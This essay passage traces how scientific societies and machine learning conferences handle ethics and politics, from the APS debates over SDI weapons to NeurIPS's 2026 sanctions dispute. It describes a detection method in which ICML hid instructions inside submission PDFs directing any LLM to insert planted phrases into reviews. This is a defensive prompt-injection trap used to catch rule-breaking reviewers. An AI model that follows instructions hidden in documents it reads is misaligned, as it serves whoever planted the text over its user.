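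Meanwhile Brian Schwartz, a physicist at MIT, petitioned for a new division of APS on physics and society. Under the society's rules, 1 percent of the members could demand one. The council did not want a division of that kind, so it invented a new type of unit, the forum, as Brian Schwartz later recalled. Then in 1971 Robert March, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed another amendment to the constitution. The members voted on all three ideas:

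| Proposal | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz amendment, 1968 | Let 1 percent of members call a vote on a public issue | Lost by three to one |
| Forum on Physics and Society, organised in 1972 | Give members sessions and a newsletter for debating public issues | Approved overwhelmingly |
| March amendment, proposed in 1971 | Commit the society to improving life for all people and to avoiding harmful activities | Lost, 3,579 to 4,388 |

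The March amendment won 45 percent of the vote, much more than Schwartz's. It stated that the society should "shun those activities which are judged to contribute harmfully to the welfare of mankind". Many physicists who liked the rest of it asked who would do the judging. The question was fair, because a physicist working on missile guidance and one marching against missiles both believed that they were serving mankind, and the amendment named nobody to decide between them.

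Organisers of a Forum session had great difficulty finding anyone to speak against the March amendment, although most voters opposed it. In the same period, they could find no member willing to defend the government's policy in Indochina. Physicists who held those views evidently did not want to argue for them in front of colleagues. A society that judged its members' opinions by what was said at its meetings would have been badly wrong, which is a strong argument for holding a secret ballot before taking a position.

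The Forum charged members two dollars a year and took no positions. It ran debates on reactor safety and arms control, and it persuaded the council to pay for two physicists to work in Congress from 1973. The council also approved the society's first technical studies, on reactor safety and on saving energy. Casper, who chaired the Forum, wanted such studies to inform public debate without producing an "APS position". He even thought the society's president was wrong to send senators advice on energy policy, because people would assume that all the members shared his view.

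### The study of directed-energy weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to develop a defence that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Planners of the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", expected to rely heavily on directed-energy weapons (powerful lasers and particle beams). That November the council of the American Physical Society (APS) authorised a study of whether the physics was advanced enough for such weapons.

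The study group had seventeen members, including people from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories and the military academy at West Point. Its leaders were Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. The group had access to secret information but took no federal money. Two foundations gave $200,000 each and APS paid the rest.

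The access gave the government some control over publication. The group submitted its report in September 1986, and the SDI office considered about half of it classified, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987). Months of negotiation followed. Defense Department security experts cleared the text, but a week later the Defense Secretary's office judged parts of it unpublishable, according to *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report* in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson. The general in charge of SDI urged the office to release the report. The version published in April 1987 left out details of some ways an attacker could defeat the defence.

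The findings were technical. All the candidate weapons needed at least a hundred times more power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. Atomic iodine lasers needed about 100,000 times more power. The group calculated that the Soviet Union could launch half a million warheads and decoys, so even if the defence destroyed 80 percent of the missiles as they rose, 100,000 objects would remain. Many of the satellites would each need a nuclear reactor just for routine operation. The group estimated that it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" to learn enough for an informed decision about whether such weapons could be effective.

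The group did not conclude that missile defence was impossible or wrong. Physics Today reported that Patel explained at the press conference that "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means". But some in Washington wanted to start building parts of the system soon. If an informed decision was at least ten years away, deploying these weapons earlier would mean paying for them without knowing whether they would work. People could accept this argument whether they thought a missile shield was a moral duty or a step towards war.

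The society's broad membership made the report harder for the administration to dismiss, because the panel included people who worked in weapons laboratories. Known opponents of SDI might have reached the same numbers but would have been easier to dismiss. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization praised the body of the report and planned to measure its own progress against it, but its *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, made the most detailed technical attack. He disputed ten points, and the two chairmen answered each one in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (1987).

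### The council adds its own statement

The day after the report came out, the APS council adopted a statement on SDI that listed some of the study's findings. The council added that even a few nuclear weapons getting through a defence would cause suffering "far beyond that ever before seen on this planet", and that there should be "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components".

Fourteen of the study group's seventeen members, including both chairmen, protested in an open letter, *The APS Council and the DEW study* (Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues, 1987). They argued that readers would see their findings and the council's opinions on the same page and might think the group had endorsed both. They also objected to being included in the council's statements on matters that "neither we nor they studied". Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who had led an APS study of reactor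 accidents, thought the council should have waited six months. After his own study, he had declined to give the nuclear regulator an opinion on anything his group had not examined, and had kept his views on nuclear power private for six months.

Val Fitch, the society's president, replied that the press had hardly noticed the statement. He had seen one reference to it, while the study had received extensive coverage. He conceded that the council might have done better not to repeat the study's conclusions.

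The study's opponents did notice the statement. Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who now chaired a committee advising the SDI programme, pointed out that the council had opposed early deployment of any part of SDI, although the study had not examined kinetic weapons, which destroy missiles by hitting them. The government then hoped to deploy these weapons first. *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used his criticism to cast doubt on the study's objectivity. The criticism of the statement was sound. The council had good reasons to worry about SDI, but it offered no technical evidence on kinetic weapons and let readers assume that the study had supplied it. The statement received one mention in the New York Times and gave critics a way to attack eighteen months of careful work.

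The programme ended in 1993 without deploying any directed-energy weapons. The study probably made early deployment harder to defend, but the collapse of the Soviet Union would have weakened the case for the weapons anyway.

The study placed no obligation on physicists, but almost 7,000 scientists and engineers took one on themselves by signing a pledge to refuse SDI research, according to Collum's *Defying the Laws of Physics*. Charles Schwartz signed it and announced that he would no longer teach courses for physics majors, because he did not want to train people for the arms race. Nobody could penalise a signatory for breaking the pledge, and keeping it meant giving up research money, which the society had never asked anyone to do.

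### Computer People for Peace

Programmers in New York founded Computer Professionals for Peace in 1968 to oppose the Vietnam War. By 1970 it also had groups in Boston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia (Dove 1970, *Computer Professionals for Peace*). That October it changed its name to Computer People for Peace because members felt that "Professional" "smacked of elitism", according to the blog post *Computer People for Peace*.

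The group pressed ACM to adopt an anti-war position, and its New York members collected 320 signatures against the military's use of technology, according to the archive Collective Action in Tech. Schwartz had gathered fewer signatures among physicists, but his came from society members and forced a ballot, while the New York petition was a protest also open to people outside ACM.

In May 1970 the group protested at a computer conference in Atlantic City with an expected audience of 25,000. Members handed out leaflets about Honeywell, a computer maker whose war work made up 34 percent of its sales, and carried black balloons marked "Honeywell Kills". The police escorted them from the floor. Joan Greenbaum, a founder of the group, recounts this in an essay for the AI Now Institute. Activists also organised a counter-conference to ACM's meeting that year, and David Burmaster published a statement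 of its purpose.

ACM gave them part of what they wanted. Its September conference included panels on the social implications of computing work. At one ACM conference, participants gave $470 towards bail for Clark Squire, a programmer and Black Panther awaiting trial in New York, and ACM promised to look into the case. A jury acquitted Squire and the other defendants in 1971. Greenbaum does not list an anti-war statement among the group's successes. Like the physicists, ACM was much more willing to host discussion than to take a position.

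The panels did ACM very little harm, but some of the activists suffered badly. Greenbaum writes that FBI agents watched and wiretapped members, and that blacklisting kept some of them out of work for several years. By then the group was also trying to form a national union of computer workers during a recession. The union never became established, and when the group closed, it offered its mailing list to Science for the People, which had grown out of the physicists' dispute.

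### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

A decade later, another group of computer scientists set up an independent body, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It began in 1981 with discussions among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, who were alarmed at the growing role of computers in nuclear weapons systems, and became a formal organisation in 1983. Most of its founders had not taken part in the earlier campaign, but they solved the same problem by leaving ACM open to people of differing views and forming a smaller, separate organisation whose position was clear to anyone who joined.

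Its best-known work concerned the part of missile defence that the physicists had left out. The APS study group had decided not to assess the software that would have to track the targets and direct the weapons. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer and a long-standing consultant to the US Navy, resigned from a government panel on that software because he believed nobody could make it trustworthy. His argument ran roughly as follows:

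1. The designers could not know in advance what the attack and its decoys would look like, so they could not specify exactly what the program had to do.
2. Large programs contain serious errors when they first go into use, and programmers normally find them by watching the programs fail.
3. Nobody could test this program under realistic conditions, because that would take a full nuclear attack.
4. The first real use would be over in minutes, leaving no time for repairs.
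5. So the country could never have good reason to rely on the system, even if it happened to work.

CPSR helped organise a public debate on the question at MIT that October and later gave Parnas its first Norbert Wiener Award. Supporters of SDI replied that the argument applied mainly to a single, tightly coordinated system. If groups of satellites could fight more or less independently, each program would be simpler and engineers could test it separately. This was a serious answer to the point about complexity, but it was less convincing about the enemy's decoys, which would be as hard to anticipate when writing a small program as when writing a large one.

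CPSR's argument was technical, as the physicists' had been, but CPSR could not offer it with the same neutrality because it was widely known to dislike the arms race. Parnas was more useful than any resolution, because he had worked for the military for years and did not object to defence work in general. ACM's council had taken a narrower step in 1984, when it declared, without opposing any weapon, that computer systems can and do fail and that this mattered especially where lives depended on them.

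CPSR later worked on privacy and civil liberties, and argued its case to Congress. It disbanded in 2013. The end of the Cold War had removed the danger that first brought its members together, and more specialised groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had started partly as a CPSR project, had taken over much of its later work. A society that people join for a cause commonly risks losing them when the cause fades or other groups take it up. CPSR had less to keep its members than ACM, whose members still needed its journals and conferences when their interest in politics faded.

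### ACM's code of ethics

ACM has a code of ethics that sets moral standards for its members' conduct. Its council adopted the current version in 2018, the first revision since 1992. Under the code, members should contribute to human well-being, avoid harm, be honest, respect privacy and not discriminate. They should also evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly and report dangers. If their organisation's leaders do not act, members may need to report the dangers outside it.

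The code is clearer than the engineers' codes on two points. Its first principle is that "all people are stakeholders in computing", which plainly includes the people a weapon is aimed at. The engineers' codes leave "the public" undefined. Unlike the IET's code, it has no exemption for defence equipment. If harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified".

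But the code leaves the justification to the people who build the system. A programmer working on a missile can argue that it will deter an invasion, while a colleague argues that it will kill civilians. Both have considered everyone affected, and the code gives no way to choose between them. The physicists who voted against the March amendment had raised the same objection.

Anyone who believes a member has broken ACM's code can complain to its Committee on Professional Ethics. The heaviest penalty is loss of membership. Neither employers nor the law requires membership, so an expelled programmer can keep the same job. ACM is not publicly known to have expelled anyone for building a harmful system. In that respect the code works as an advisory guideline, although it formally allows expulsion.

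For other offences, such as plagiarism, ACM can bar people from publishing in its journals and conference proceedings. For a computer scientist at a university, this is far more serious than expulsion, because hiring committees look at publications. ACM uses the penalty to protect the research record and has not tried to extend it to the effects of researchers' systems on the public.

### Whether reading the code changes decisions

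A code without penalties could still be useful if it changed how members think. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, of North Carolina State University, tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories, each ending in an ethical decision about software. They told some participants to consider the ACM code when answering and gave a control group no such instruction.

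The study found no effect. Both students and professionals who had the code in front of them answered much as the control group did.

The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the 168 participants fell into two equal groups, each story had a yes or no answer, and about half the control group answered yes, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about twenty percentage points or more. It could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten. But the code was more likely to have an effect in the experiment than it would be at work. The participants had just received it along with an instruction to use it, and they risked nothing by giving the right answer. A developer at work may not have looked at the code for years and may face a deadline or an angry manager.

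The result casts doubt on whether societies can change conduct simply by telling members about their rules. Hardly any of the physicians in Farber's second survey knew of guidelines on executions, which suggested that better publicity might help. McNamara and his colleagues told developers about a rule and saw no change. But the AMA's list tells physicians which specific acts are forbidden, while a developer who reads that they should avoid harm probably agreed already and still has to decide whether a particular system is harmful.

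## What machine learning conferences already require of authors and reviewers

Machine learning conferences have refused publication more boldly than ACM has. They have rejected hundreds of papers because of how the authors wrote them or reviewed other people's work, and NeurIPS has a written rule against some weapons research.

### What a conference controls

In most sciences, journals decide what gets published, but in machine learning that decision falls mainly to conferences such as NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, about a quarter, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Employers and universities treat an acceptance as evidence of ability. A doctoral student may have only three or four accepted papers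 when looking for a job, and must wait months after a rejection for another major conference's decision.

The organisers also choose the reviewers and set the conditions for taking part. One condition, on sanctioned institutions, caused a separate dispute in 2026. The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) allows the conference to revoke a paper's acceptance if no author presents it in person, in Sydney or at a satellite site. If authors secretly arrange a favourable review, NeurIPS can reject all their current papers, penalise them at future meetings, inform their employers and give their names to other conferences. ICML also keeps a list of violators, which it may show to journals and conferences that ask, under its *Peer-review Ethics*. A researcher on such a list could have trouble publishing at any major venue in the field.

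Most authors are not members of the organizations that run the conferences. They do not elect the NeurIPS board, and many of the rules are written by volunteer chairs who change from year to year. Dissenting members of the APA could collect signatures and force a ballot in 2008, but an author who dislikes a NeurIPS rule can only speak at a town hall meeting or complain online. ICML's chairs surveyed researchers twice before settling their 2026 rules on AI in reviewing, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*, but they were not obliged to follow the results.

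### From impact statements to a code of ethics

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's "potential broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. Under the call for papers, organisers could reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for instance if its primary purpose was harm or injury. Technical reviewers were to judge only the technical contribution. Michael Littman, the communications chair, explained in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* that if someone flagged an ethical problem, a second group would read the paper and have to approve it before it could be accepted.

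A year later NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) says the checklist goes beyond the statement to cover reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. Authors must still complete it, but NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" answer is usually not a reason to reject a paper. It also tells them to reward authors for being open about possible harms. This is sensible, because authors who expect to be penalized for admitting a risk will leave it out.

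NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. In much of the code, NeurIPS only asks authors to think about an issue or disclose it. For example, they "should consider" whether people could use their technology to injure others or discriminate against them. A few rules are firmer. Authors must pay research participants at least the local minimum hourly rate and respect the licences on datasets. NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems".

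None of the large engineering institutions has a rule like this last one, but it covers very little. Suppose a team trains software to find vehicles in drone footage. An army could use it to choose targets, or a relief agency to find people stranded by a flood. If the team had both uses in mind, or just wanted a better score on a standard test, increasing lethality was not its primary goal. The rule mostly applies to authors who announce that they want to make weapons deadlier, and a weapons laboratory with such a result would often rather keep it secret. NeurIPS is not publicly known to have rejected a paper under it.

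### What happens to a flagged paper

Imagine a 2026 submission about recognising people by the way they walk, whose authors filmed shoppers in a street without asking them.

1. A technical reviewer flags the paper on the review form, in this case under privacy and consent or under human rights, which includes surveillance. The area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, can also flag it. The form asks reviewers not to lower their score at the same time, since nobody has confirmed the problem yet. If the violation is obvious, they can skip the ethics review and take it straight to the area chair.
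2. Ethics reviewers read the paper, mostly during two weeks in July. They are volunteers who take up to five papers each, as NeurIPS (2026) explained when it advertised for them. They describe the risks and suggest remedies, which here might include blurring faces or withholding the footage.
3. The authors see the comments, without the ethics reviewers' names, and can reply. NeurIPS does not reveal publicly that anyone flagged the paper, and it publishes the ethics reviews of an accepted paper only if the authors agree.
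4. The technical reviewers and the area chair consider the comments along with the science. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the whole selection, can reject it on ethical grounds alone.
5. If they do, the authors can normally expect detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS can also investigate after publication, and for a violation of the code it can withdraw the paper and inform the authors' institutions.

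NeurIPS has published these counts for the first four years:

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Result on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 received ethics reviews | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | Ethics chairs recommended rejecting 4 dataset papers or accepting them on conditions |
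| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not given |

The 2020 results cover only papers that had already received strong technical reviews (NeurIPS, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board*, 2021). In 2021 every flagged paper was eligible for an ethics review, so the two years are not directly comparable. The 2022 figures are uncertain. The table uses those from NeurIPS (2023), but the 2022 chairs, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, reported 500 flagged papers in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022).

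All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted on conditions in 2021 eventually appeared. The organisers rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) says the goal was "not to police submissions" but to prompt reflection. NeurIPS's rules are binding norms, since it has rejected papers on ethical grounds, but an author in 2021 had very little reason to fear them.

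### Computational linguists and security researchers

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose members work on language technology, adopted a code of ethics in 2020. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes the ethics reviews and checklist that ACL conferences also use. Reviewers at its 2021 North American conference sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers (8 percent) to the ethics committee (NAACL, 2021), compared with 3 percent at NeurIPS that year.

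ACL now tries to limit the number of papers flagged for ethics review. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers must justify each flag in writing, and ethics chairs screen the flags before assigning a full review. Such a rule might have helped NeurIPS in 2022, when 115 of 419 flagged main-track papers were flagged without any category of concern, and 103 of those had no apparent ethical problem. For ACL's 2025 conference, its *Ethics Chair Handbook* asked ethics chairs to screen flagged papers within 48 hours and find two reviewers for each where possible. The ethics reviewers make recommendations to the people who decide, as at NeurIPS.

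Security researchers have had more trouble with ethics because they often experiment on systems that other people are using. In the best-known case, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, to see whether its maintainers would notice. They did not ask the maintainers for consent. A leading security conference accepted the paper, but the authors later withdrew it. Reviewers had referred the authors to their university's ethics board, which concluded that the work did not count as research on human subjects. Security conferences evidently could not leave ethics to universities, and they began to form their own committees.

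For *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four top security conferences published in 2024 and interviewed 24 researchers, including some who had been reviewers or chairs. Authors often reported that an ethics board had approved the work, that they had protected participants or that they had warned a company about a flaw before publishing it. They seldom discussed whether the benefits of the research outweighed its harms. The interviewees strongly wanted research to be ethical but differed in the values they considered and the decisions they reached.

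In 2025 one of the four, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory. The rule surprised many authors, and the organisers rejected more than 20 percent of the papers in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied what such rules are for. They analysed 99 calls for papers from the four conferences and 37 review forms, and interviewed 20 junior and senior researchers, including current and former chairs. The interviewees mainly wanted to raise awareness and prevent the publication of unethical work. They complained that the rules were complicated, differed between conferences and changed from year to year. Hantke and colleagues found that the main obstacle was researchers' lack of training in ethics, which conferences tend to leave to universities. They proposed a steering group for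 the whole field and started an open wiki on research ethics.

Twenty interviewees cannot represent a whole field, and a study that recruits people to talk about ethics may attract those who care about it. But the calls for papers also show that requirements differ between conferences, which supports the complaint about inconsistency.

### Hundreds of rejections over AI

In March 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of its submissions, because 398 of their authors had broken a promise about using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, when reviewing. That is about a hundred times as many papers as NeurIPS rejected from its main track on ethical grounds in 2020 and 2021 together. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML did this. The conference had two policies, one that banned reviewers from using LLMs and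 one that let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review. It did not impose the ban on any reviewer who strongly preferred the second policy.

The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. People checked every match. The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used an LLM despite being under the ban, and calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. If a reviewer they caught was reviewing on behalf of their own paper, the organisers rejected that paper. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using an LLM in more than half of their reviews.

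The trap caught only people careless enough to give the PDF to a chatbot and copy out the answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban admitted to using an LLM. ICML had about 17,000 reviewers, so the trap very likely missed most of the violations. Dudík, one of the conference's chairs, also reports an experiment that randomly assigned some reviewers to one of the two policies. The policy had almost no effect on papers' scores or on which papers ICML accepted.

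This makes the penalty look harsh, since the banned behaviour may have done little damage to decisions. The organisers imposed it because these reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rule and other people relied on that agreement. Some authors do not want anyone to put their unpublished work into a chatbot. This seems to me a good reason to punish the reviewers, but their co-authors lost the paper as well. A student could lose a year's work because a colleague was lazy about reviewing somebody else's. ICML had few alternatives. Reviewing is unpaid and many people would not mind losing it, so the paper was the only thing ICML could take away that the reviewer cared about.

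NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its own 2026 submissions. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found them while reviewing a paper and at first recommended rejecting it because he thought its authors had planted them. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) quotes his objection that a healthy reviewing culture cannot come from "treating your reviewers as suspects". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from a chatbot.

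The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, went further and policed the authors' prose. It required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, a program that estimates which passages AI wrote, and acted on the results:

- It rejected 77 papers in which Pangram attributed at least 90 percent of the passages to AI.
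- It rejected another 79 that scored at least 80 percent and had something else against them, such as an author with several suspicious solo papers.
- It rejected 22 that scored at least 50 percent and whose authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.
- It gave the authors of 123 other papers until 15 June to prove from earlier drafts that the ideas were theirs and that they had checked the text.

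Decisions on the 178 papers in the first three groups normally could not be appealed. False alarms were probably rare. When the organisers ran Pangram on 159 papers from another conference that predated ChatGPT, none scored 50 percent or higher. But the organisers admitted that they often could not tell whether authors had used AI responsibly, and they put the burden of proof on the authors. The AMA holds a hearing before it expels a physician, even though expulsion does the physician little harm.

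Other conferences have similar rules. ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 papers for breaking rules on procedure or content. Its policy is to reject papers that use LLMs extensively without disclosing it. In 2025 NeurIPS reversed 11 decisions because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, negligent area chairs in 2026 may have their own papers rejected and even be banned from future meetings. ICML also limits "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many near-identical papers by the same author, and can reject everything that a violator has submitted.

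Enforcement is still patchy. In *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reported that papers accepted by NeurIPS contained more than 100 AI-invented citations. Inventing a source violates the NeurIPS code of conduct, and anyone can detect it by looking up the source.

### Why procedure is easier to police than purpose

Breaches of procedure are usually easier to prove than harmful aims or uses. An organiser can see that an ethics section is missing or that a review contains two planted phrases. To show that a paper on tracking vehicles is really about killing people, the organiser would have to know what the authors intended or predict how others will use the method.

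People who break a procedural rule have also usually agreed to it, and nearly everyone benefits when others keep it. Researchers who build surveillance systems and researchers who campaign against them both want careful reviews of their own papers. The IEEE could count on similar agreement among its members when it supported the BART engineers. A rule against surveillance research would deprive some authors of their main subject and offend the companies that employ them. Careless reviewers harm other authors, who complain loudly to the organisers, but most people under surveillance have never heard of NeurIPS and so are unlikely to complain to it.

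The penalty also works better for rules about procedure than for rules about dangerous research. A bad review matters only inside the conference, so deleting it solves the problem. But a dangerous method already exists by the time somebody submits a paper on it. NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers online before it decides, and they can send a rejected paper to another conference. Rejection punishes the authors but leaves the method available for misuse. Rejection could still influence what authors work on next, if they expected other conferences to reject the same kind of work.

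Conferences can still enforce rules about purpose. The position paper chairs enforced a similarly vague standard, "peripheral changes" to a text, by acting only on the cases they thought clearest. NeurIPS could enforce its weapons rule the same way by rejecting only papers that openly aim at lethality, which its handbook already gives as an example of a clear violation. However, the chairs had a strong motive to act against AI-written papers, which were adding to the work of overloaded reviewers, and they have no such practical reason to look for weapons research.

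### Inconsistency, self-censorship and box-ticking

The organisers' own figures show how inconsistent ethics review can be. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. For about a quarter of the papers that two ethics reviewers read, one reported an ethical problem and the other reported none. Bengio and colleagues replied that nobody should expect perfect agreement and that clearer guidance would help. Technical reviewers disagree too, and authors can tolerate some inconsistency as long as ethics reviewers only give advice. It would be much less acceptable if rejections on ethical grounds became common, because an author's career could depend on which reviewer got the paper.

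Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, raised a different worry after the four rejections in 2020. He thought some reasons for rejection, such as biased data, could be legitimate, but that organisers could easily start rejecting papers because they disliked the results or the questions. Researchers who expect this may avoid a subject, and nobody can count the papers they decide not to write. In 2021, authors withdrew 29 percent of flagged papers, against 20 percent of all submissions, and NeurIPS accepted only 16 percent of flagged papers, against 25.6 percent overall. But some reviewers had flagged papers because they were poorly presented, so the flagged group probably contained more weak papers. NeurIPS reduces the risk by keeping flags out of public view, and Luccioni and colleagues preferred educating authors about potential harms to penalising them, noting that ethical standards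 differ between countries.

The complaint about box-ticking is harder to answer. Several of the security researchers in the 2026 interviews warned that too many rules would lead authors to do no more than comply, for instance by having an LLM write the ethics section. Such a section would satisfy a rule like USENIX Security's without anyone having thought about ethics. The experiment that found no effect from ACM's code also suggests that a document alone changes little.

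Comments from someone who has read the paper may do more. In 2021 authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews at NeurIPS, less than a third, and some improved their papers significantly, but the research was already finished by then. The NeurIPS process may have had more effect through the organizations that imitated it. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited it when they set up their own ethics reviews, which feed into decisions about whether to approve a project. A researcher who hears an objection at that stage can still change the project, for example by asking the shoppers for permission before filming them.

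## The 2026 dispute over NeurIPS and sanctioned institutions

In March 2026 NeurIPS published a rule about where authors work, whereas the rules on ethics and reviewing at machine learning conferences mostly concern what authors do. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and within four days NeurIPS had apologised and withdrawn most of the rule.

### From the handbook to the apology

NeurIPS released the handbook for its main track on Monday 23 March. Under one clause, the conference's foundation could not accept papers from sanctioned institutions because US law obliged it to comply with "sanctions and trade restrictions". The foundation counted peer review and publication as "services", which US law forbids Americans to provide to certain people and organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

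To show which institutions it meant, NeurIPS linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions for the US Treasury. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) pointed out that the tool covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. Huawei appeared in the search results, so an engineer there who checked would have concluded that NeurIPS would reject any paper from the company. Co-authors at unlisted universities also had reason to worry. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) interpreted the ban as covering collaborators, and named the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk as being in the database. Reuters added the chipmaker SMIC and noted that Huawei had previously sponsored the conference.

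Researchers soon began refusing to work for NeurIPS. Caixin reported on 26 March that Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, both of the Chinese technology company Tencent, had declined senior roles. For the first time since 2020, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois declined to review. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, also refused and called the policy "absurd". The refusals came at a bad time for NeurIPS, because papers were due in six weeks.

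On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the main Chinese society for computing researchers, asked all computer scientists in the country not to submit anything to NeurIPS or do any work for it. Guangming Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reported that the CCF also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues if NeurIPS did not promptly correct what the CCF saw as a mistake. Chinese researchers care about the list because universities use its conference rankings to judge their work.

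The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated federation of scientists and engineers, went further two days later. In its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped taking applications for travel funding to NeurIPS and redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars. It also said it would no longer accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" when researchers applied for its projects. It made one exception, promising to recognise a paper's influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated it fairly.

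NeurIPS (2026) apologised later that Friday and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It said that it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations and that the volunteer organising committee was "particularly saddened to learn" of the error.

### Which institutions the law covers

The US government keeps several lists of foreign organisations, and they have very different effects. Three matter here:

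| List | Kept by | Main effect | Chinese institutions | Barred by the corrected NeurIPS rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) | Treasury | Freezes their US property and forbids Americans almost all dealings with them, including services | Hundreds, by one count | Yes |
| Chinese military-industrial complex companies | Treasury | Stops Americans from investing in their shares | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii | No |
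| Entity List | Commerce Department | Requires a licence to send them US goods and technology | Huawei, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University | No |

Only the SDN list carries a general ban on services. SenseTime is on a different list, so an American may not buy its shares but may review a paper by its researchers. OFAC's search tool searches the Treasury's lists together, so readers had to notice which list a company was on. NeurIPS had not explained that this mattered.

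Journalists also had trouble telling which institutions were excluded, so a doctoral student in Harbin could hardly have been expected to know. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) included Harbin and Beihang among the sanctioned institutions, but a search of OFAC's tool would probably not have found either university, because the tool does not cover the Commerce Department's list. An automatically generated summary on Caixin's site wrongly put Huawei on the SDN list.

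The corrected rule is narrower but still excludes people. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars papers from an SDN or from anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". Baptista (2026) says the SDN list often targets militants and drug traffickers, but the Treasury also uses it against companies and research bodies. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, reports that about 873 Chinese entities are on it. Even if that figure is only roughly right, some of them may employ engineers who want to publish.

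The rule does not explain what "affiliated" means. If the Treasury listed a university in Iran, a student there who had nothing to do with the reasons for the listing would presumably be unable to submit. It is less clear what would happen to a visiting professor, or to a former student finishing a paper elsewhere. (The corrected text also places OFAC in the State Department, which is a strange mistake to make when correcting a mistake about sanctions.)

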